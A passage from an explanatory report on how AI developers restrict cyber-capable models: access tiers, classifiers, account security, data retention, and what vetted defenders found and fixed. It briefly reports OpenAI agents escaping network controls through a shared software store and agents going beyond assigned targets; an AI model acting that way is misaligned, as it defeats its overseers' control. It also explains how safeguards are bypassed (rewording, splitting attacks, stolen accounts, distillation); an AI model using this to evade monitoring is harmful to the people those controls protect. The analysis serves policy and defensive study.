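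The charge is weaker if it means that Anthropic exaggerated, because AISI's independent network tests also found a clear advance over earlier models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, told Platformer that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary", and expected that in about six months open-weight models would match the leading ones at finding flaws. Statements from Glasswing members deserve less weight because the members had received free access. Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which is one reason he asked outside experts.

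The restriction could have served Anthropic even if the danger was real. Kelsey Piper, a writer quoted in Platformer, pointed out that a private company now held powerful zero-day exploits for almost every well-known piece of software. Anthropic alone decided which other companies would get access. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects.

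OpenAI's preference for wide access also fits its commercial interests. Thousands of verified users are potential customers, and Matin made the remark about winners and losers a week after a competitor had chosen which organisations would get its model. What each company gave up is better evidence of its motives. Anthropic sold no general access to its best model for nine weeks. OpenAI paused training, accepted higher computing costs and shelved a finished model shortly before its planned release. Marketing alone would hardly explain shelving the model, since news that one model cannot be trusted to stay within its limits does little to help sell the next. But OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and a second serious incident might have harmed it more than the delay did.

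Competition seems to have influenced the rules more clearly than it influenced any single release. Anthropic cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason for dropping the pledge to pause. It replies to critics that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research. This is plausible, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, and none can test it without stopping.

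On 30 November OpenAI called for the leading developers to agree on common thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that cautious companies do not lose business to reckless ones. It cited its own September pause as a safety measure that had set it back against its rivals. Such an agreement would remove much of the excuse for relaxing the rules when a rival does. It could also protect the companies already ahead, and OpenAI itself asked for rules that would not give one company a monopoly.

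## How access controls work and how well they hold

A developer that restricts a cyber-capable model has to enforce the restriction on every request, and OpenAI and Anthropic use several layers of controls to do this. They train their models to refuse prohibited requests and use classifiers to block them. They limit who can send requests through identity checks, strong authentication and approved networks. They also store records so they can look for misuse that got through, and can withdraw a customer's access to stop it from continuing.

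### Refusals, filters and the safety margin

Developers train the model itself to refuse forbidden requests, but a persistent user can sometimes get past this by rewording them. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden cyber requests.

Blocking classifiers are the next layer, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company decides what they block. Anthropic classes requests to build a chain of exploits as harmful, and requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous because a defender could have sent them. Fable 5's classifiers block both kinds, along with some requests that are probably innocent, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. The margin exists because many jailbreaks get only slightly past the classifiers, and the answers they obtain are then usually ones that Anthropic blocked only as a precaution.

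A filter can block far more requests from honest users than from attackers. As an invented example, suppose a model receives a million requests, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's will block 99 hostile requests and about 50,000 innocent ones. Only about one blocked request in 500 is hostile, so a block is very weak evidence against the user, and the developer can't close accounts on that basis alone.

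Anthropic has since narrowed what it blocks. SecurityWeek reported that the company expected its classifiers to intervene about 85% less often on Claude Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, but the classifiers still block it from searching compiled programs, writing exploits and doing penetration testing (authorised practice attacks). In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Source-code searches help companies check their own software, but they also help anyone looking for flaws in an open-source library.

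A bypass of Fable 5's filter prompted the American export order of June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. To repair the filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags routine coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't measure how well the filter would block a new one.

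Outside testers have generally found the cyber safeguards on the leading public models hard to defeat, but not impossible.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could obtain the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed over whether the finding justified withdrawing the model.

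### Who gets into Anthropic's programme

On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access. All three include Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, with fewer blocks at higher tiers. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
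|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Account security | Second login factor, keys replaced weekly | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
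| Other safeguards | None listed | Outbound network controls, background checks | Outbound network controls, background checks |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The volunteers who maintain the attachment library could apply for Defense Access as individuals by providing a government identity document and possibly a live selfie. The e-mail company would provide its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it would also have to show that it has a real security programme and competent testers, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. A small testing firm can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements make a front company more expensive to set up, but still possible.

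Identity checks establish who opened an account, and authentication is meant to stop anyone else from using it. A criminal can trick an employee into typing a password and a six-digit code into a fake website. Phishing-resistant login prevents this by using a device or stored credential that works only with the real site. Programs often log in with an API key instead, a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. Under Defense Access, Anthropic limits these keys to seven days. From 15 December, it will also require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access and stop accepting long-lived keys.

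Outbound network controls restrict which outside systems a customer's computers can reach. They make it harder for a thief to send stolen data elsewhere. They can also stop an agent from attacking a stranger's server, which most of the other entry requirements cannot do. But they work only as well as they are configured. Anthropic asks applicants to attest that they have these controls, which is weaker than an inspection. OpenAI had network controls in place when its agents got out through the shared software store.

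Anthropic can reject applicants who meet the technical requirements. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risks that someone could divert the capabilities to another purpose or compel a customer to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for Specialized Access. Members of Project Glasswing move into that tier without a new review for the models they already use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

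Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the models for clients. Under a "managed service", the firm's own staff must operate the model and review everything the client receives, so the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. The hospital could therefore benefit from a restricted model without holding an account that someone might steal. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

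### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber had a similar structure in May 2026. The public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders got the same model with fewer classifier blocks, and a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and similar work. OpenAI showed the differences using a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When asked to write and document an exploit for the flaw, the default version refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions of React. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable program to test it on, but would not use it against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared an attack on the live address but tested it only locally, where it took control of a test service.

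Requests to attack a live address are the hardest to control, because an address in a prompt doesn't prove that the user has permission to attack it. OpenAI wrote that wider access would depend on greater confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Its safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems, even for verified defenders. From 1 June, individuals using its most permissive models had to switch on stronger account security. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system was phishing-resistant.

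Anthropic's programme adjusts the safeguards around shared models, whereas OpenAI's top access level used a separately trained model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. At first, this model differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in agreeing more readily to security work, and OpenAI did not expect it to be much more capable. In June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that an updated version reproduced known vulnerabilities in 85.6% of cases on the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. After the update, the top level offered a somewhat more capable model as well as fewer refusals, which made its accounts more attractive to steal.

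In the same update, OpenAI introduced the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which lets vetted security companies use OpenAI's models to protect their customers. OpenAI's later Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red tiers separate its own customers by the kind of work they do, much like Anthropic's Defense and Red Team tiers.

### The same attack under different permissions

Anthropic tested its tiers by giving Opus 5.5 the same ten CyScenarioBench challenges under different permissions. Each challenge requires a model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. The model attempted each challenge five times per tier, for a total of 50 trials in each tier. The table combines Help Net Security's results with the figure for the model without safeguards, which comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

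| Permission | Trials the classifiers blocked | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 (68%) |
| No safeguards | Not applicable | 67.6% |

The results in the first three rows differ because of the permissions, since the model and the tasks stayed the same. An honest penetration tester without approval would get no help with these tasks, while a criminal using a Red Team account would get about as much help as the model can give. The classifiers can distinguish incident response from a multi-stage attack, but they cannot distinguish an authorised attack from a crime, because the two may use identical commands.

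The tiers rely on different layers. Defense Access has no default limit on users and a two-day target for decisions, but its classifiers stopped most of the attacks. Red Team Access has few classifier blocks and depends on vetting, account security and monitoring. Help Net Security reports that real-time filters in this tier still stop actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware. No Red Team trial triggered a block, so the benchmark did not test how well those filters work.

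Neither outlet mentions anyone trying to disguise a request or get around the classifiers. If nobody did, the first row shows only how the filters handle open requests for help with an attack. An attacker who splits the operation into innocent-looking pieces or has a working jailbreak could get much more help. Testing for that would require skilled people to try to defeat each tier's safeguards.

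The sample is also small. If the trials were independent, 34 successes in 50 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 54% to 79%, so the close match with 67.6% is partly luck. The four successes under Defense Access would fit a rate from about 3% to 19%, and all four could have come from one easy challenge. It is also unclear from "at some point" how much the model helped before the block. An attacker blocked just before the final stage would already have most of the operation and might complete the rest by hand or with another model.

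### Stolen accounts, insiders and copied answers

Layers of security work best when an attacker has to defeat each one separately. Suppose that classifiers let through 1% of harmful requests from the public, and that monitoring misses 20% of those. Then 0.2% of harmful requests escape both. Someone who steals a Red Team account gets past the identity check and faces almost no classifier blocks, so monitoring may be the only obstacle left. In this hypothetical case, 20% of the thief's harmful requests go unnoticed, 100 times the rate for the public.

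Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved the theft or misappropriation of business customers' credentials. These cases are hard to detect unless the developer can monitor traffic for unusual behaviour, because the thief and the real owner use the same account and differ mainly in what they ask for, when, and against which targets.

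A dishonest employee is harder still to detect, because he has the right device, passes the login check and may do very similar work as part of his job. Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce this risk. Anthropic limits each customer's Red Team users to the team named in the application, and suspends the programme across all of a customer's workspaces if the customer exceeds its limit. At a hypothetical rate of one user in 1,000 misusing access each year, a Red Team customer with 75 users would have about a 7% chance of at least one case in a year, and 200 such customers would average 15 cases a year in total. Even with careful vetting, misuse by at least one user becomes more likely as a programme grows.

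Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it can remove customers who serve clients without approval. The models run on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so a customer who loses access cannot keep using them. But the customer keeps anything they have already obtained, including exploits that still work.

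In distillation, someone sends a model large numbers of prompts and trains another model on its replies. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but it runs without the original's safeguards. OpenAI said in November that some attempts to misuse its models came from groups trying to copy them. A vetted account would be especially useful for distillation because it returns answers that the public version would block. Limits on users help a little, as does the rule that clients of a managed service never see raw output. The volume and pattern of requests may reveal the copying, but only if someone can examine the requests together.

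### The dispute over stored data

A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many, because each request may look harmless on its own. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Detecting such an operation requires keeping the requests and comparing them.

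Such attacks are one reason for the 30-day retention rule that Anthropic introduced for its Mythos and Fable models in June. Many businesses were used to zero data retention, under which the developer stores none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic admitted that the policy would "be unpopular" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, according to Metz's Bloomberg article *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Customers objected on social media. Security teams have a particular reason to worry, because their prompts can contain private source code and details of unfixed flaws, which anyone who broke into the stored records could use to find targets.

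Anthropic's compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public testing in November after work with more than 100 customers. The customer keeps the data for 30 days in its own cloud storage and holds the encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which periodically scans the data for signs of an attack. If it finds any, the customer gets an alert with details of the related records and decides how to respond. Anthropic also gets an alert, but its staff cannot read the conversation.

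This should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank can tell whether its employee sent a suspicious request at three in the morning. It can also recognise when an agent has gone beyond its instructions. Help Net Security lists break-ins to internal databases and outside systems among the cases the scans may catch. This layer addresses alignment risk more directly than the others because it covers what an agent did after a trustworthy user started it.

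Letting customers store their own data and receive the alerts works less well when the customer is the attacker, because the alert warns them and Anthropic has to decide whether to withdraw access without reading the evidence. Under its standard arrangement, Anthropic's programme requires people to review the automated flags. Customers who store their own data gain privacy, but the developer is less able to investigate them.

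A larger gap will remain until the new system is generally available. Organisations exempt from data retention on Mythos or Fable can use every model in the verification programme internally without any data being stored. A Red Team customer with that exemption faces few classifier blocks and leaves no record from which Anthropic could reconstruct an attack spread over many requests. Even an honest customer can have a login stolen or run an agent that oversteps, though these may well be the customers Anthropic trusts most.

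OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible users of its most advanced models, so Anthropic's worry about competitors was reasonable. Metz reports that OpenAI is also running early tests of "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from the company even during processing. Automated filters might still run inside such a system, but if one flagged a conversation, OpenAI's staff could not open it to check whether it was a penetration test, a crime or an agent that had left its assigned target.

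## What vetted defenders found, what was fixed and who was left out

The case for giving a model to vetted defenders first depends on what they do with the head start. Anthropic has published detailed figures from Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members found a very large number of flaws, but it is much harder to tell how many have been fixed.

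### What the totals count

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the programme began. By then, the company and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

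The next totals came in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. A little over 33,000 of these flaws were rated serious, about three times the May figure, which counted only serious flaws. The other three-quarters had lower ratings or no rating yet.

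Partners also reportedly issued more than 9,300 patches, equal to about 7% of the 129,000 findings, but that percentage isn't a fix rate. Both totals combine 33 reports, and ETV Bharat notes that the organisations sorted their findings in different ways. If one partner reported 1,000 flaws and 800 patches, and another reported 9,000 flaws but didn't mention patches, dividing the totals would give 8%, even though the only partner with a known record fixed 80%. One patch can also close several flaws, and a flaw found in late July may not have had a patch by the time its owner filled in the survey.

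Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners took part in the survey. A rough calculation gives this some support. By June the company had admitted or invited about 200 organisations, so the 33 reports cover about a sixth of them if each came from a different partner. The reports averaged about 3,900 verified flaws. For the true total to be five times higher, the other 167 organisations would have had to find an average of about 3,100 each, nearly four-fifths as many.

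That is a lot to expect, because most of those organisations joined in June or later and had at most two months before the survey period ended, compared with almost four for the original members. Partners with impressive results may also have been more willing to report them. But one or two very large software makers missing from the survey could make up much of the difference. The published figures make a substantial undercount likely, but they don't establish the factor of five.

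### How many findings were real

Anthropic says that by 22 May it had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and estimated that 6,202 were of high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of the 6,202.

The reviewers confirmed 1,587 findings as real, which is the 90.6% cited earlier, but agreed that only 1,094, or 62.4% of those reviewed, were serious. The model therefore seldom reported a flaw that didn't exist, but it overestimated the severity of nearly a third of the real ones. Maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first, so someone has to correct these ratings before the list is of much use. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings and expected almost 3,900 serious flaws, which assumes that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones.

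One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge security certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The library's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

Mozilla is the clearest example of a defender fixing what it found. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found for version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity and fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April.

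Mozilla could work this fast because it owns the code and already had a system for handling bugs. It ran the model on top of its existing automated testing, which tried many test files in parallel, merged duplicate findings, filed the bugs and took each patch through checks to release. Even after the 271 fixes, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more high-severity flaws in the same browser.

Publicly available models also helped. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks. It attributed this speed mainly to the companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The number of repairs may therefore depend as much on who owns the code as on access to the strongest model.

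### Why cheaper discovery does not mean cheaper repair

Pesoli and colleagues study what they call bugonomics, the economics of finding, proving and fixing software flaws. For years the most visible prices were those that governments and brokers paid for working attacks. One broker offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day in 2024. AI models make it cheap to produce a list of suspected flaws, though they don't make working attacks cheap overnight. This mostly benefits defenders who have a lot of code to check, but the people who have to deal with the list then become the scarce resource.

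The paper divides the cost of the work by stage, and a simplified version of its formula is

**cost per accepted fix = (search + validation + repair + review and release) / (N × π)**

Here N is the number of suspected flaws the model reports, and π is the share that are real. Validation costs money for every suspected flaw, while repair, review and release cost money only for the real ones.

As an invented example, suppose a model reports 1,000 suspected flaws at a computing cost of $50 each, and half are real. People need three hours to check each report and another 13 hours to repair each real flaw and release the fix, at $100 an hour. The search costs $50,000, checking costs $300,000, and repairs and releases cost $650,000. That comes to $1 million for 500 fixes, or $2,000 per fix. If the search were free, each fix would still cost $1,900.

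Now suppose a better model reports 1,000 flaws, of which 90% are real. The cost per fix falls to about $1,690 because people waste less time on false alarms. But the team now has 900 flaws to repair instead of 500, and the total workload rises from 9,500 hours to 14,700. A volunteer team would therefore fall further behind, even though it fixes more flaws per hour.

The finder pays for the search, but maintainers do most of the review and release work. A laboratory with plenty of computing power therefore has little financial reason to stop searching when maintainers can't take on more work.

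Before Anthropic reports a finding, a person reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. By 22 May the company estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers and had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, taking two weeks per patch on average. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

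Anthropic explained the low number by saying that most reports were still well within the usual 90-day period, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that the people who do this work were already overloaded. By early June, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of every severity to maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them.

A finished patch still has to reach the machines that need it. Anthropic's May update mentioned a Palo Alto Networks release that gave customers over five times the usual number of patches to install. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. The problem is worse in power grids and waterworks. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source* explains that operators cannot simply switch these systems off, so known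 flaws stay open for years.

On 8 October, six months after launching Glasswing, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The day before, Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* had reported the same concern from outside experts, who welcomed faster discovery but considered repair the bottleneck.

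### The argument over 217 fixes

Some critics think the programme has achieved very little. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's ledger of its open-source findings. By 2 November Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings but had publicly listed only 7,349 of them, and it had marked 217 as fixed. Since early September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, called this "a staggering failure".

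Few flaws were fixed by any count, but 217 out of 37,966 is misleading. Most of the 37,966 are suspected flaws that no person had checked and no maintainer knew about, so nobody could have been expected to fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic had more than 29,000 suspected flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand.

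The ledger also seems to miss many fixes. Lbath and colleagues counted 629 fixes among 5,087 reports, or about 12%, on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, which the company updated on the same day. Garrity himself found 442 published vulnerability records that credit Anthropic, twice as many as the fixes in the ledger. None of these sources fully explains the difference. Part of it may be a delay in recording fixes, since Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally and in bulk.

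All of these counts omit partners' repairs to their own products. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and judged the criticism partly justified and partly a misreading. He points out that when a member such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches its own software, the fix does not appear in the public ledger. Outsiders can therefore measure the part of the programme that depends most on volunteers, but not the part where repair is probably fastest.

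Garrity also notes that attackers have used only two of the 442 recorded flaws. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because finding them early was meant to let people fix them before an attack. It does suggest that the average finding prevents very little harm. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's count for 2025, in which attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of breaches. Slightly more breaches began with stolen passwords, which attackers can use even if defenders find every bug.

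Garrity's figures on duplicates may be more important. Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 listed findings, or 23%, as duplicates. Garrity had warned in September that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to discover it first. A duplicate is still a real flaw, so the figure doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are valid. Some of the duplicates may already have been public when Anthropic found them. But if many were found independently, secrecy protects an unpatched flaw for much less time than suggested by the old estimate that 5.7% of flaws are rediscovered each year.

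### Sending unreviewed reports

Anthropic responded to its backlog by sending unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything in bulk. By October it had sent nearly 5,000. It then launched OSS Scanner, a free service that projects can choose to join. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, describes the service's output as model-generated reports that no person has reviewed. Each contains an explanation, a demonstration of the flaw and a proposed patch.

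In a trial, human reviewers confirmed 85 of 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical, identified 11 as duplicates and rejected one. The results for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were much worse. Its maintainers had published 34 of the scanner's reports by early November. Of the 25 they had assessed, they confirmed six (24%), all as low severity, and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. They had yet to assess the other nine.

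Both results can be accurate. The trial covered only findings rated serious, whereas none of the confirmed curl flaws was serious, and a heavily examined program has fewer easy flaws left to find. Projects also differ in what they accept as a vulnerability. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of reports confirmed ranged from about 5% at curl, counting all reports it received in 2025, to 97% at wolfSSL. The 24% is an improvement on curl's 5%, but a volunteer still reads about four reports to find one minor flaw.

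Human review makes a difference, but it is hard to say how much. The next table shows how often code owners fixed reported flaws in six programmes that Lbath and colleagues compared.

| How the report reached the code's owner | Programme | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through testing built into the owner's own work | OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
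| As a selected report | Google Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
| As a selected report | Big Sleep, Google's bug-finding agent | 87 | 94% |
| In bulk | syzbot, automated testing of the Linux kernel, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| In bulk, after review by a security firm | Anthropic | 1,871 | 25% |
| In bulk, without review | Anthropic | 3,216 | 5% |

The syzbot figures cover 2019 to 2023 and don't involve language models, so maintainers were struggling with bulk reports well before Glasswing. The programmes differ in the software they examine and in how serious and recent their reports are, so comparing the shares is not a fair test of the reporting methods alone. Anthropic's unreviewed reports may be newer or less urgent than the reviewed ones. Still, the pattern gives some support to Anthropic's original choice of partners, since finding a flaw seems to help most when the finder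 can also fix it.

### What a decade of public records shows

The best outside check on the benefits comes from Lbath and colleagues, who work at the American standards agency NIST and at universities in France and the United States. They looked for changes in public vulnerability records instead of relying on laboratories' reports. Their main source is the CVE list, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number and a short description. The version of 31 October 2026 contains 304,028 records published since 2018. They combined it with bug trackers, vendors' advisories, public exploit collections and the American government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

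Organisations published 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly number almost quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. The change remained when the researchers compared the same organisations and the same types of flaws, so a different mix of organisations and flaws does not fully explain it.

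Where the researchers could date the faulty code, monthly reports of serious flaws at least ten years old were also 6 to 11 times their 2025 level. They could date most of the Linux kernel's records but only 2 to 3% of the others, so the increase may not hold for software in general. There was no sign in the data that the supply of old flaws was running out.

AI is an obvious explanation, but the records can't show how much of the rise it caused. Only 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026, less than 3% of the total, name an AI system as the finder, and most name no tool. Software owners published 2.8 times as many records about their own products as before, while outside researchers and bug bounty programmes published 1.6 times as many. This difference is more suggestive, because owners could always read their own code, so something probably made reading it more productive.

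The rise in discoveries did not noticeably change how fast people fixed flaws. In the sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories, the median time to fix a flaw in 2026 stayed within its usual range. The most recent quarter had a median of 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixes. Google's Chrome team did get somewhat faster, though. It took a median of 44 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026, and 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system.

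Attacks did not noticeably speed up either, judging by the government catalogue. In 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the record, later than the one to two days typical of 2020 to 2025. The security firm Mandiant reports that the average time from patch to attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, but that was before language models were finding flaws in real software.

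The median time to fix a flaw can stay stable while the backlog grows, because it covers only flaws that somebody fixed. For example, a vendor might receive 100 reports in one year and fix all of them, with a median of 100 days. If it receives 300 the next year, fixes 150 at the same speed and ignores the rest, the median is still 100 days, but half of that year's flaws remain open. The low share of bulk reports that maintainers fixed suggests that something similar is happening in open source.

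The data on attacks have a similar weakness. The median time from disclosure to attack would not change if the number of attacks doubled but their timing stayed the same. Attacks that a patch prevented are also not recorded. Lbath and colleagues therefore allow two explanations. Defenders may have handled more flaws without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways that the catalogues capture.

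The study also cannot measure the effect of restricting Mythos Preview, because defenders used public models during the same months and there is no comparison case in which Anthropic released the model to everyone in April 2026. The records are equally consistent with a head start that helped defenders and one that made little difference because attackers were slow to use the technology anyway.

### Defenders outside the first circle

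In April, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* described Glasswing as an "elite and limited commercial consortium". It named eight members, all large American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Members' patches can protect outsiders too, since a hospital in Kenya can install Microsoft's updates. But nobody at Microsoft will examine the payment system that a Kenyan bank wrote for itself. Organisations with locally built software are also the least likely to qualify for membership, because fewer people elsewhere depend on their code.

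The programme's June expansion added organisations in energy, water, healthcare and communications in more than 15 countries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was reportedly due to receive access, but almost two months after the launch the two sides were apparently still negotiating the terms. Even if all 15 or so countries had been African, most of Africa's 54 countries would still have had no new member.

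In October Anthropic replaced invitations with applications, which lets smaller organisations seek access. CNA reports that the most accessible level, Defense Access, is open to security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Requiring researchers to have such a record is a sensible check on identity and purpose, but it could exclude many useful people. Lbath and colleagues found that 70% of the credits for flaws disclosed in 2026 went to finders with no earlier credit on record. The number of finders rose from 3,987 to 10,326 in a year.

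The same figures suggest that people without access to restricted models are not helpless. Thousands of newcomers found real flaws in 2026, and very few of them can have had such a model. The researchers think increasingly capable public and open-weight models helped make this possible. Early access probably matters most for the hardest targets, such as heavily audited code, where restricted models still had a clear lead over public ones.

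Some approved users may still have too little access for their work. Defense Access blocks most multi-stage attacks, as Anthropic intended, but independent researchers sometimes need to build part of an attack to show that a flaw is serious. Two bug bounty programmes now require proof with every report. Only organisations can apply for the level that permits exploit development, so independent researchers have to write the exploit by hand, use another model or join a firm.

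OSS Scanner partly addresses the complaint that volunteers have no access. The maintainers of the attachment library in the earlier example could have their code searched by one of the strongest models without passing a check on their laboratory or paying for computing time. Because Anthropic runs the model, they also can't lose control of an agent, and they have no account that someone could steal to attack others with the model. But they must check the list of suspected flaws themselves, which is the work they had least time for.

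Help with repair would do more for them. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort through reports. Lbath and colleagues advise funders to pay for reviewing reports, writing patches and applying fixes to older versions before paying to find more flaws. They also advise anyone who uses AI to find flaws to confirm each one and attach a proposed fix. Maintainers accepted 69% of the AI-written patches that one programme submitted after human review.

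Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, also launched in October, tries to bring help to the operators of industrial systems. It offers models, threat research and on-site engineers, starting with 11 firms that power, water and transport operators already rely on, including Dragos, Rockwell Automation and Hitachi. A small waterworks could benefit through its supplier without hiring a security team or applying for an account, but it would still have to find a time to stop its pumps and install patches.

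## Misuse and comparable models outside the controls

Vetted users of Mythos Preview had an advantage over attackers only while attackers had nothing comparable. The easiest alternative to get is an open-weight model, which anyone can download without an identity check. Published estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones range from four months to more than a year.

### Estimates from four months to fourteen

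AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested two Chinese open-weight models and counted how many months each was released after the closed model it matched. Each model had five attempts at 70 short tasks that tested single skills, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). GLM 5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

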